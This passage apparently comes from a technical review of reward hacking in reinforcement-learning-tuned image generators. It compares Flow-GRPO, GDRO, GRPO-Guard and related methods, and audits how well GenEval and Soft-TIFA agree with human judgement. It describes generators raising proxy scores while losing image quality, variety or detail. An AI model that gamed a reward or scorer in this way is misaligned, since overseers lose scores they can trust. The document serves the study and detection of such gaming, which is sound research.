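Two published values also don't match the formula. Applying it to the ratings gives 0.565 for GDRO on text rendering, where the table lists 0.570, and 0.395 for the rival method DPO on GenEval, where the table lists 0.416. Neither difference changes the ranking.

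### What GDRO does differently, and what it costs

GDRO trains on pictures made in advance, 16 for each prompt, so it doesn't need to sample from the changing generator. It first turns the rewards of a group of pictures into probabilities:

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\tau)}$$

A small temperature τ concentrates the probability on the best pictures. The generator's own preference for picture i comes from an implicit reward,

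$$s_i=-\beta\left(\lVert v-v_\theta\rVert^2-\lVert v-v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2\right)$$

where v is the correct velocity for a noisy version of the picture, and v_θ and v_ref are the predictions of the tuned and original networks. If the tuned network predicts a picture better than the original did, s_i is positive. The method converts these values into probabilities p_i in the same way and trains the network to reduce −Σ q_i log p_i. It then removes the top picture and repeats the comparison on the rest. Because this loss depends only on differences between pictures, even the best picture could become less likely during training, and the team added a term to prevent that.

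GDRO took 68 GPU-hours to reach about 0.85 on GenEval, compared with 250 for Flow-GRPO and 295 for DanceGRPO, a closely related method. Reaching 0.87 on text rendering took 30, 60 and 75 GPU-hours respectively. These are training hours on A100 GPUs, and *GDRO* does not list the GPU time used to generate the 800,000 pictures for the GenEval prompts. If the figures leave that time out, the real saving is smaller.

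At matched GenEval scores, GDRO's pictures had somewhat more coherence and style than Flow-GRPO's, but less than the untuned model's. GDRO's corrected score also eventually stopped rising. In one text-rendering run, a looser constraint (β = 6 instead of 12) raised the OCR score to 0.85 by step 100, but the pictures had stripes across them.

### GRPO-Guard's gold score

*GRPO-Guard* uses a second score that does not contain the proxy. Its gold score is the average of three reward models, each divided by its value for the untuned model:

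$$G=\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{H}{H_0}+\frac{I}{I_0}+\frac{U}{U_0}\right)$$

H is HPSv2 (an earlier version of HPSv3), I is ImageReward and U is UnifiedReward. The subscript 0 marks the untuned model. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 1,860 steps of Flow-GRPO on GenEval, the three ratios are 0.81, 0.80 and 0.92, so G is 0.84.

The ratios are somewhat arbitrary. ImageReward can be negative and UnifiedReward's scale starts at 1, so dividing a score by its initial value does not give a true percentage of quality. But all three scores fell, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on this division.

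| Generator and method | Training reward | Proxy, before → after the change | Gold, before → after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.84 → 0.89 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | Text accuracy | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.99 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 23.1 → 23.3 | 1.16 → 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.88 → 1.02 |
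| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | Text accuracy | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.96 → 1.02 |

"The change" refers to GRPO-Guard's correction to the training method, and the figures describe finished models. To follow quality during training, GRPO-Guard used PickScore as the gold measure for the GenEval and text runs. The curves show that under the original methods, the proxy rose quickly while PickScore fell sharply. PickScore stayed much steadier with the correction. These curves directly match the definition of overoptimization, with a preference model in place of human judgement.

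The gold score can also miss hacking. When PickScore was the training reward, the gold score rose to 1.16, but the team found nearly identical faces from different starting noise, and bodies with distorted proportions. Like ImageReward on its own, the gold score can't detect a loss of variety. Its three scorers also resemble PickScore, since all are designed to predict human preferences.

Training on text accuracy also lowered the compositional score, GenEval, from 0.63 to 0.52, so a generator can get worse at drawing the right objects while it gets better at spelling. He et al. got the same drop with the same base model and reward, but no drop when they added a KL penalty and left out the division by the standard deviation.

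### How the clipping change works

Flow-GRPO adjusts the generator several times using each batch of pictures, so the generator soon differs slightly from the version that made the batch. For each denoising step, the program computes a ratio r_t, the step's probability under the current generator divided by its probability under the earlier version. Once the ratio for an above-average picture exceeds 1.0001, the program stops making that step more likely. This limit, called clipping, should prevent excessive changes.

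The *GRPO-Guard* team found that it did not work for above-average pictures. When each step is a Gaussian draw, the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\log r_t=-\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta t}-\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}}$$

where Δμ is the difference between the two generators' predicted means, ε is the random noise in the step, σ_t its strength and Δt the step length. The first term is never positive, so it pulls the ratio down. Suppose the second term is 0.0002 and the first is −0.0003. The ratio is then about 0.9999 and the limit has no effect, although the second term alone would have triggered it. In the team's measurements, Flow-GRPO never reached the upper limit. It reached the lower one, which restrains changes from below-average pictures, mainly in the final step.

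GRPO-Guard removes the first term and multiplies the rest by σ_t√Δt, which leaves −Δμ·ε. The upper and lower limits then take effect about equally often. It also reweights the steps, which reduces the variation in adjustment size between them from about twentyfold to about 2.5-fold.

Tests that added these parts one at a time on the text task support the explanation. Removing the first term clearly slowed the decline in the gold measure, and evening out the steps slowed it further. But *GRPO-Guard* calls the faulty clipping the root cause of the hacking, and its GenEval result on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium doesn't support that, since the correction recovered only 0.05 of the 0.16 lost. *GRPO-Guard* also used a lower learning rate than the original method (a third as high on this model), so the corrected clipping may not account for all of the improvement. The paper acknowledges that no such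 fix can remove errors in the reward itself.

The team also asked people to compare 100 pairs of pictures for each of the GenEval and text tasks. People clearly favoured the corrected method on image quality and overall quality. Both pictures in each pair came from tuned models, so the comparison shows that the original method did more damage at a similar proxy score. It does not show that the original method's pictures were worse than the untuned model's.

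### White backgrounds and other measured cases

He and colleagues report a clearer rise and fall in a run that used DiffusionNFT, a faster training method. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with a KL penalty and measured it at two points.

| DiffusionNFT run | GenEval | HPSv3 | ImageReward | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 0.83 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
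| KL penalty, 400 steps | 0.72 | 11.51 | 1.14 | 22.54 | 13.87 |
| KL penalty, 1,200 steps | 0.90 | 10.04 | 0.89 | 21.96 | 13.70 |
| No penalty, 400 steps | 0.94 | 5.66 | 0.62 | 21.85 | 11.78 |

All three preference scores rose at first and then fell while the GenEval score kept rising. The turn is visible without choosing a constant or weights, and it lies somewhere before step 1,200. The run also shows that a KL penalty can delay overoptimization without preventing it. A proxy is hackable, by He and colleagues' definition, if maximizing it leaves the true reward below that of the original model. At 1,200 steps, HPSv3 was past its peak but still above its starting value, while PickScore was below its own. Even under this stricter test, then, whether GenEval counts as hackable depends on the evaluator.

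Their own method, GARDO, showed a smaller decline in its text-rendering run. Between steps 600 and 1,400, the OCR score rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and the GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.60. In their counting experiment, GARDO matched the unpenalized run's accuracy on the trained counts and exceeded it on ten objects, 38% to 28%. Protecting quality therefore need not reduce accuracy, at least as GenEval's detector measures it.

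*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (CRD) describes what the loss of detail looks like with several methods. DiffusionNFT tended to produce uniform backgrounds, often white after GenEval training. No GenEval prompt asks for a background, which is the same gap that the GDRO team found. The paper shows the white backgrounds in example pictures but doesn't count how often they occur. The *GRPO-Guard* team looked at a hacked generator's predictions during sampling and found that the predicted scene already contained little beyond the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, while the picture was still mostly noise.

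The text-rendering results in the CRD study are more extreme. DiffusionNFT reached a text accuracy of 0.97, but its ImageReward was −0.81, compared with 0.87 for the untuned model. Another method, AWM, also reached 0.97, with an ImageReward of −0.64. When AWM used classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the prompt's influence on each step, it scored 0.96 on both text accuracy and ImageReward. The two AWM results thus differed by only 0.01 in the proxy but by 1.60 in the second score. The CRD team chose early checkpoints for these rival methods, before the hacking became worse.

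They offer an explanation that applies to any method that keeps replacing its reference model. If each round of training reaches the ideal distribution for its penalty and then becomes the reference for the next round, the result after K rounds is

$$p_K(x)\propto p_0(x)\exp\left(\frac{K\,R(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where p_0 is the original distribution, R the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Ten rounds with a given β then have the same effect as one round with a tenth of it. Real training doesn't reach the ideal distribution in each round, so the penalty weakens more slowly than this. The CRD team therefore kept an additional penalty towards the original model and multiplied its strength by the picture's reward. Poor pictures could change freely, while successful ones had to stay close to what the original would have made. Their model scored 0.93 on GenEval with an ImageReward of 0.98,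 and its aesthetic score was slightly above the untuned model's.

### Do these results contradict Flow-GRPO?

Liu and colleagues' claim of very little reward hacking applies to training with the KL penalty. Differences in settings explain most of the conflict with later reports of severe hacking.

| Study | Base model | KL penalty | GenEval | Change in second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | SD 3.5 Medium | Yes | 0.95 | ImageReward 0.87 → 1.03 |
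| Liu and colleagues | SD 3.5 Medium | No | 0.95 | ImageReward 0.87 → 0.44 |
| *GRPO-Guard* | SD 3.5 Medium | No | 0.94 | ImageReward 1.06 → 0.85 |
| He and colleagues | SD 3.5 Medium | No | 0.95 | ImageReward 0.83 → 0.73 |
| He and colleagues | SD 3.5 Medium | Yes | 0.81 | ImageReward 0.83 → 0.97 |
| *GDRO* | FLUX.1-dev | Not reported | 0.89 | Style 3.24 → 3.09 |

*GRPO-Guard* switched the penalty off, and its result agrees with what *Flow-GRPO* found without it. Jie Liu, the first author of *Flow-GRPO*, also co-authored *GRPO-Guard* and GARDO.

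In its supplement, *GRPO-Guard* adds a penalty to Flow-GRPO on the text task, with a coefficient of 0.04. The penalty substantially slows the rise in reward. Papers that propose a faster method have a reason to use the unpenalized version as their baseline, since it reaches a high proxy score quickly, but that version also shows the most hacking.

Training length doesn't neatly explain the remaining differences. The unpenalized run by He and colleagues lasted 2,000 steps, or around 220 GPU-hours at their reported speed, and its ImageReward score fell by 0.10. In the *GRPO-Guard* run, which lasted 1,860 steps, the score fell by 0.21, though on different prompts. Liu and colleagues saw a drop of 0.43. These runs used the same base model and no penalty, and reached nearly the same proxy score, but their ImageReward losses varied about fourfold, so a single run gives only a rough idea of how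 much hacking to expect.

The *GDRO* result is harder to explain. FLUX.1-dev's images had become almost flat drawings at a GenEval score of 0.89, below the 0.95 that Liu and colleagues reached with little loss of quality. The cause could be the base model, a missing or weak penalty, or the high learning rate, and the published settings don't show which. The result would contradict Liu and colleagues only if *GDRO* had used a comparable penalty, and even then only for FLUX.1-dev, since their claim was based on a different model.

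## How far GenEval's detector agrees with people

Many of the results so far rely on GenEval scores. In 2023, Ghosh and colleagues reported that the detector agreed with people 83% of the time, not far below the 88% agreement between pairs of annotators. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated the check on newer generators and found much larger errors, mostly because the detector now rejects pictures that people accept.

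The audit covered eight generators released between 2022 and 2025, with one picture for each of GenEval's 553 prompts. Six of the generators also made pictures from longer, rewritten prompts, because their developers had trained them with such prompts. Three annotators labelled each of the 7,742 pictures, giving 23,226 annotations. They answered yes or no to whether the picture matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed. The second question was meant to keep judgements of quality separate from judgements of the match. Only the answers about the match count in the results, so the audit doesn't measure the loss of quality that reward training can cause. All three annotators agreed on 85.1% of the pictures, and the majority vote decided the rest.

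The gap in the table is the human score minus the GenEval score, computed before rounding.

| Generator | People | GenEval | Gap | People, rewritten prompts | GenEval, rewritten prompts | Gap, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | −2.4 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 5.4 | 85.9 | 79.2 | 6.7 |
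| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 7.4 | 92.8 | 82.5 | 10.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 10.1 | 95.3 | 79.6 | 15.7 |
| BAGEL | 87.7 | 78.8 | 8.9 | 95.1 | 86.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 11.0 | 94.8 | 87.2 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 17.7 | 96.7 | 82.1 | 14.6 |

The detector and people gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 similar scores, but they may still have disagreed about many individual pictures. If they disagreed on 17% of them, as in the 2023 study, the numbers of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pictures must have been nearly equal. At that rate of disagreement, the gap in scores for 553 pictures has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance could explain the gap of −2.4 points for Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not the gap of 17.7 points for Gemini.

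### The detector rejects good pictures

People judged 6.9% of Gemini's pictures to be wrong, so the detector can have wrongly accepted at most 6.9%. Because the detector scored Gemini 17.7 points too low, it must have wrongly rejected between 17.7% and 24.6% of all Gemini's pictures. It therefore accepted only 74% to 81% of the correct ones.

Kamath and colleagues trace such errors to the detector's training on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. COCO's dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them, and the detector labelled a dining table drawn by BAGEL as a bench. For "toothbrush above a bus", BAGEL drew a toothbrush in the air above a bus, and the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird, probably because COCO's toothbrushes are in bathrooms or hands while its birds are often in the sky. The rules also cause errors. In a correct picture of a suitcase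 under a table, the objects' bounding boxes overlap heavily, so the position check is likely to fail. The annotators had more flexible instructions, which let them count an object as "above" another either in the scene or on the flat picture.

Reward hacking would produce the opposite error, where the detector accepts pictures that people reject. The two errors can occur in the same model and partly cancel, so a small gap after training would not rule out hacking.

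Because the detector under-credits correct pictures, training can also raise the GenEval score without making more pictures correct. In the audit, at least a tenth of FLUX.1-dev's pictures were correct but rejected by the detector. If tuning changed only the style of those pictures so that the detector accepted them, the GenEval score would rise by at least ten points and the human score would stay the same. That would be a Goodhart effect, but not reward hacking unless the pictures also became worse.

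In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) examined the public Flow-GRPO models on the prompt "a purple bear". The original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium always drew a purple toy. GenEval's detector has a separate label for teddy bears, so it rejected all of these pictures, but every one passed when Zhang and Liu checked for a teddy bear instead. The model trained with a KL penalty kept drawing toys. The one trained without it drew an animal and passed every time, but all its pictures had the same pale background. Many people would accept the toy as a purple bear, so much of the score gain on this prompt may not be an improvement by human judgment.

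### Drift, and a gap that can grow without it

Kamath and colleagues call the problem benchmark drift, meaning that the detector stays the same while generators' pictures move away from the kind it can judge. Their audit supports this across generators, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training a generator on the GenEval score. The eight generators differ in design, size, training data and release date, and the audit never compares one generator before and after that training.

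The rewritten prompts come closer to a controlled test, since the generator and the detector stay the same and only the generator's input changes. Rewriting the prompts raised the human score for all six generators. It widened the gap for four and narrowed it for Qwen-Image and Gemini, so longer prompts don't change the error in a consistent direction.

Accuracy complicates the comparison further, because the gap can widen even if the detector's error rates never change. Let p be the true share of correct pictures, s the share of correct pictures that the scorer accepts, and f the share of wrong pictures that it accepts. The measured score is

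$$m=s\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose the scorer accepts 80% of correct pictures and 5% of wrong ones. A generator with a true accuracy of 60% scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.50, which is 10 points too low. One with a true accuracy of 95% scores 0.76 + 0.0025 = 0.7625, which is 18.75 points too low. The error is larger for the better generator because it produces more correct pictures that the scorer can wrongly reject and fewer wrong ones that it can wrongly accept.

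Fixed error rates can explain part of the audit's results. A detector that accepted 91% of correct pictures and 10% of wrong ones would come within half a point of the published scores for both Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts. The same rates would give Gemini 85.4 with the original prompts, but its actual score was 75.4. On this rough estimate, about 8 points of Gemini's gap would have appeared without any drift, and the other 10 arise because the detector judges Gemini's pictures less accurately. The table also supports a real difference between generators because, among the seven results with a human score above 92, the gap ranges from 7.6 to 17.7 points, too widely for a single pair of error rates to explain.

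### Recovering the true rate, before and after training

Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve the equation for the true accuracy:

$$p=\frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, a score of 0.7625 gives (0.7625 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.95, as it should. The correction works only if the rates come from pictures like the ones being scored. It also becomes unstable when s and f are close, because any error in the measured score is divided by their difference.

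Reward training is likely to change both rates, since it favours whatever the scorer accepts. Suppose tuning leaves the true accuracy at 60%, but the scorer now accepts 95% of the correct pictures and 30% of the wrong ones. The score rises from 0.50 to 0.69. Correcting it with the old rates gives an estimated accuracy of 85%, an apparent gain of 25 points when the true accuracy has not changed.

The published scores suggest that such a change has happened. A measured score is a weighted average of s and f, so it can't be higher than both. Liu and colleagues' tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.95, so the detector must accept at least 95% of its correct pictures, assuming that it accepts correct pictures more readily than wrong ones. By the same reasoning as for Gemini, it accepts at most 90% of the correct pictures from the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. This evidence is indirect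 because the two models differ in size, but Bhatnagar's human check of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium also found that the detector rejected fewer correct pictures after tuning.

After training, GenEval wrongly accepted fewer pictures with extra objects. Its official rule passes most such pictures, while the reward that Liu and colleagues used gives full marks only for the exact number. Zhang and Liu found that 13% of the original model's pictures passed the official rule but failed the exact one, against less than 3% for the tuned models. Training raised the official score from 0.64 to 0.94 and the exact score from 0.51 to 0.91, so the benchmark understated the improvement on this point. Zhang and Liu used the same detector for both scores and had no human labels, so they couldn't measure how often the detector was wrong about the tuned models' pictures.

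Measuring the error rates again need not take many labels. A team can have people check a random sample of accepted pictures and another of rejected ones, then combine the results:

$$p=m\,a+(1-m)\,b$$

Here a is the share of accepted pictures that people judge correct, and b is the share of rejected pictures that they judge correct. With a GenEval score of 0.95, if people approve 90% of the accepted pictures and half of the rejected ones, the true accuracy is 0.855 + 0.025 = 88%. Most of the pictures are accepted, so they need most of the labels. With 200 accepted pictures labeled, the standard error would be about two points.

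### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

With rewritten prompts, people accepted at least 94.8% of the pictures from each of FLUX.1-dev, BAGEL, Qwen-Image and Gemini, so even a perfect scorer would find little difference between them on GenEval. Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 to be harder. Its 800 prompts combine 40 objects, half of them from COCO, with colours, materials, patterns, numbers from two to seven, positions in depth and actions such as "chasing". Each prompt has between three and ten "atoms", the separate things a picture must get right, such as the number, colour and object in "three pink pigs".

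A picture is correct only if all its atoms are. In the human study for GenEval 2, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. If each atom independently had an 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of prompts would be correct, so the low result can be explained without assuming that long prompts are especially difficult.

The benchmark's scorer, Soft-TIFA, asks a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, one question per atom. Like TIFA, it checks the elements separately, but fixed templates write the questions, so none of the atoms can be missed. Like VQAScore, it uses the model's probability for the expected answer instead of a plain right or wrong. For a prompt with N atoms, where P(a_i) is the probability of the expected answer to question i, the two versions of the score are

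$$S_{\text{AM}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(a_i),\qquad S_{\text{GM}}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(a_i)\right)^{1/N}$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the share of correct atoms, while the geometric mean (GM) is meant to estimate whether the whole picture is correct. In Kamath and colleagues' example, FLUX.1-dev drew the wrong numbers of bicycles and cows for "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". The two counting questions received probabilities below one in ten million, and the other five received 0.99. The AM is 0.71 and the GM is about 0.01.

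The geometric mean is much less strict when the vision-language model's probabilities fall between 0 and 1. If one atom out of ten gets a probability of 0.01 and the others get 1, the score is still 0.63, even though the picture is wrong. This probably helps explain why Soft-TIFA overstated whole-prompt accuracy for all eight generators. It gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 a score of 5.2 where people gave 2.5, and it gave Gemini, which GenEval had scored too low, 44.6 where people gave 31.0.

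Soft-TIFA can still rank pictures well. With Qwen3-VL, its geometric mean had an AUROC of 94.5% against the human labels, while VQAScore had 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%. These figures seem to pool different prompts, so they aren't comparable with the within-prompt AUROCs that Kim and colleagues reported. Short prompts are easier to draw and tend to score higher, which helps any scorer in a pooled comparison. Soft-TIFA's advantage also depends on the vision-language model. With GPT-4o, VQAScore reached 91.2% and Soft-TIFA 90.6%. Soft-TIFA was also far too strict about actions, giving FLUX.1-dev, BAGEL, Qwen-Image and Gemini an average of 31.4 where people gave 65.0.

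### The evidence that Soft-TIFA drifts less

Kamath and colleagues tested for drift by running VQAScore and Soft-TIFA with three vision-language models released between August 2024 and September 2025. VQAScore's agreement with people was high for generators older than the vision-language model and fell for newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less. The two methods differed in a similar way when the generators were given rewritten prompts instead of the originals. Both methods judge the pictures against the original prompt in either case, so only the pictures change.

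| Vision-language model | VQAScore AUROC, original → rewritten | Soft-TIFA (GM) AUROC, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 89.1 → 83.7 | 93.1 → 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 89.8 → 85.2 | 92.9 → 92.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 93.5 → 90.5 | 94.2 → 94.4 |

Kamath and colleagues suggest that a simple question about one atom is less sensitive to a change in style than a question about the whole prompt, but they accept that Soft-TIFA may also drift once pictures have changed enough. Newer generators may also make subtler mistakes, which would lower agreement even if style had no effect.

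None of this tests Soft-TIFA under optimization, where training favours the pictures that the scorer overrates.

### Generators trained against Soft-TIFA

In 2026, *Flow-DPPO* used Soft-TIFA's geometric mean as a training reward. The team made 20,000 prompts from GenEval 2's templates and tested on the 800 official ones. The ranges cover five or six training methods.

| Generator | Before training | Soft-TIFA as the only reward | Soft-TIFA with three other rewards |
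|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 12.4 | 56.6–85.8 | 39.9–51.6 |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | 25.4 | 82.7–92.6 | 46.8–57.7 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 23.3 | 87.6–91.6 | – |

The best of these scores are about twice Gemini's 44.6. Partial credit for nearly correct pictures can't explain an average above 90, which requires the vision-language model to find almost every atom in almost every picture. Either the generators became far better at compositional prompts, or they learned to make pictures that Qwen3-VL misreads. Scores on other prompts don't show which happened. PickScore, CLIP and HPSv2 rose and then fell, which *Flow-DPPO* attributes to overfitting the reward, but none of them reliably checks numbers or positions. The lower scores in the last column are also ambiguous, since the other rewards (CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2) may have prevented exploitation or just competed with real improvement.

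Researchers have therefore trained generators against Soft-TIFA, but *Flow-DPPO* reports only automatic scores and example pictures. Without human labels for pictures from the tuned generators, we can't assume that the AUROC of 94.5% holds for them.

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check with a different judge. Its generators learned from the corrections of a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on half of the GenEval 2 prompts. On the other half, Qwen-Image-2512's score rose from 33.9 to 45.3 under Soft-TIFA and from 50.4 to 59.2 under InternVL3.5-38B, a vision-language model from another family. Its score on the original GenEval, which uses a detector, rose from 73.9 to 77.3. The improvement is probably real, since three such different scorers all showed a gain. The check is only partial because the training used written corrections rather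 than the Soft-TIFA score itself, and the gain was much smaller than those in *Flow-DPPO*.

Soft-TIFA has no question about unrequested lighting, much as GenEval has no check for a missing background. In the same study, Li and colleagues told the correcting model to add warm sunset light to every scene it described. After training with an earlier method, Qwen-Image-2512 put sunset light in more than 80% of its test pictures, although the prompts did not ask for it. Its Soft-TIFA score still rose from 31.8 to 37.6.

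### GenEval-trained models on GenEval 2

GenEval 2 can also test generators that were trained on the older benchmark. In *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned the 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 on GenEval together with HPSv2, CLIPScore and PickScore. The tuned model failed less than half as often on GenEval as the standard four-step version, scoring 0.905 compared with 0.772. On GenEval 2, its score was only slightly higher, at 0.276 compared with 0.240.

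The small gain on GenEval 2 doesn't prove that the generator exploited GenEval's detector. GenEval 2 has longer prompts, larger numbers and actions that GenEval doesn't test, so a generator could learn GenEval's skills and still fail on most GenEval 2 prompts. Part of the GenEval gain could also come from the detector accepting the kinds of correct pictures it previously rejected. That would bring no similar gain on GenEval 2, which uses a different scorer.

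In *Read It Back* (2026), BAGEL was trained with a reward from a multimodal language model instead of GenEval's detector. It scored 89.8 on GenEval, almost the same as Huang and colleagues' model, but 34.3 on GenEval 2. Kamath and colleagues had measured 23.1 for BAGEL without this training, so the gain was around 11 points, compared with less than 4 for FLUX.2. Training with this reward may have improved skills that transfer better, or the reward may share some of Soft-TIFA's errors, since both rely on models that take both images and text as input. The two studies also used different generators and training prompts.

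Some developers have stopped treating GenEval as their main test. *DeFlowCritic* (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval prompts with a learned reward, and it describes the benchmark as close to saturated for such a model. It uses GenEval only for comparison with earlier work and takes its main results from GenEval 2 and T2I-CompBench++, whose prompts were not in the training data of either the generator or the reward model.

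## What the cases show about held-out evaluators

A second evaluator is useful to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the training score. The five main studies chose their second evaluators in different ways, and only some had people look at images from the tuned generators.

| Study | Proxy | Gold measure | Held-out evaluators | Human check | Where divergence appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
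| Kim and colleagues | ImageReward, PickScore or TextNorm | Human judgement, mainly of the match with the prompt | None | Comparisons of finished models | Image quality, after reinforcement learning on TextNorm |
| Liu and colleagues | GenEval's detector, text accuracy or PickScore | Automatic scores for image quality | DeQA, ImageReward, UnifiedReward and an aesthetic predictor | None of prompt accuracy | Quality and variety, most clearly without a KL penalty |
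| Hong and colleagues | HPS, a detector, the ORM, or HPS with the detector | No single measure; mainly realism and well-formed objects | The judges of LMM4LMM, EvalAlign and WISE | Labels for 202 test pairs, none for the final models | Realism under HPS; malformed objects under every reward |
| *GDRO* | GenEval's detector or text accuracy | A score combining the proxy with UnifiedReward | UnifiedReward | 21 people, on the text task only | Detail and style, while the proxy still rose |
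| Kamath and colleagues | GenEval's detector, as a benchmark | Majority vote of three annotators | None needed | 7,742 pictures | Newer generators, which the detector scores too low |

None of these studies had people judge pictures at regular intervals during training. *GDRO* comes closest, because its voters compared the untuned model with two Flow-GRPO checkpoints. All the turning points in the earlier sections therefore come from automatic scores.

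### Three results that share a name

Researchers use the term reward hacking for three different results, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

False credit occurs when a scorer accepts a picture that doesn't show what the prompt requested, as with the turtles under the word "sixx". The five studies contain little direct evidence of it, because finding it requires a person to compare pictures from tuned generators with their prompts. In the text task of *GDRO*, the OCR program seems to have misread some correct lettering at first, so part of the later rise in its score was neither a real gain nor false credit. The known errors of GenEval's detector are also mostly rejections of correct pictures. The clearest measured case is in Bhatnagar's study, where a vision-language judge accepted too many of the wrong pictures that a related model had picked in best-of-16 selection.

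There is much better evidence that generators lose qualities the proxy doesn't measure. People saw lower image quality in the studies by Kim and colleagues and the *GDRO* team, and automatic scores fell in the other studies that trained generators. Which quality suffers depends on the proxy. When Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2 on a preference reward alone, the generator got worse at following the prompt. Gemini rated the tuned pictures as more faithful in fewer than half of the comparisons, and the share kept falling with more training. When the reward was their own preference model, the tuned pictures stayed at least level on aesthetics. Ban and colleagues explain that a single preference score lets a gain in looks make up for a missing object. Similarly, Ghosh and colleagues designed GenEval as a set of separate checks because preference models mix aesthetics, realism and prompt matching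 in one number.

Loss of variety can be seen only by comparing several pictures for the same prompt. People who judge one picture per prompt would miss it, just as ImageReward failed to detect it in the Flow-GRPO model that Passaro and colleagues examined.

A human test can also miss a loss if raters are asked only which picture is better. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares Stable Diffusion 3 tuned with Flow-GRPO and with a new method that keeps updating the reward model. Whenever the generator's pictures outscore reference pictures made by Qwen-Image, the new method adjusts PickScore to tell the two sets apart. Flow-GRPO and the new method reached almost the same PickScore, 22.82 and 22.78, but people preferred the new method's image quality in 70% of comparisons. With text accuracy as the reward, both methods scored 0.91, and people preferred the new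 method's aesthetics in 85.3% of comparisons.

Mao and colleagues compared their own models with the untuned one, asking separately about aesthetics, match with the prompt and quality. The answers diverged, which a single overall vote would not have shown. The model trained on PickScore won 72.6% of comparisons on aesthetics but did somewhat worse on quality. The model trained on text accuracy won 77.6% on matching the prompt but did somewhat worse on aesthetics.

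### Degrees of independence

The weakest check uses new prompts with the same scorer, as Liu and colleagues did in their tests with new objects and higher counts. It can rule out simple memorization but can't reveal an error in the scorer.

Testing on new prompts can still show how far a result depends on the original test set. Ban and colleagues chose their checkpoints on 1,000 prompts from Arena. On those prompts, their final model had a 66.0% win rate against the untuned FLUX.2. The win rate fell to 60.1% on 791 public prompts. They suggest the public prompts are simpler and leave less room for improvement, but choosing checkpoints on the Arena prompts may also have inflated the 66.0% figure.

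A new scorer built on the same backbone is a somewhat stronger check. The backbone is the large pretrained network that developers adapt into a scorer. PickScore and HPSv2 both started from CLIP, so both may misjudge a picture that CLIP represents badly. Scorers can also depend on each other through their labels, as with the ORM, which was trained on GenEval's verdicts. In the work by Ban and colleagues, one model, Qwen3.6-27B, is the backbone of the preference reward, answers the checklist questions and looks for known faults. The same visual errors may affect all three uses, even though the questions differ.

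A scorer from a different family has a different design, backbone and source of labels, as when a VQA model checks a generator trained on a detector's reward. The two scorers are less likely to share quirks, but they may have learned from similar photographs and may ignore the same quality in an image.

Human raters are the most independent check, although their answers depend on what researchers ask. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected more than 100,000 annotations using four rating formats. A metric that did better than others in one setting could do worse in another, and they conclude that stable results require more than one set of prompts or annotations.

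Independence also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the test by Hong and colleagues, the quality predictor MANIQA was unrelated to any of the rewards, yet it scored the faulty picture higher in 60% of the pairs. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) tested scorers on sets of pictures with a growing number of known errors. The metrics based on vision-language models, including TIFA, did not significantly outperform the simpler CLIPScore, particularly on hard errors that generators had made naturally. Newer vision-language models may do better, but a developer should test a held-out evaluator before relying on it.

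### DreamSync: an early test at several levels

Sun, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSync*, trained a generator with one VQA model and then evaluated it with the same model, another model and people. Their method has four steps:

1. The generator makes eight pictures for each of about 28,000 prompts.
2. BLIP-2 answers questions about each picture, and a second model, VILA, rates its aesthetics.
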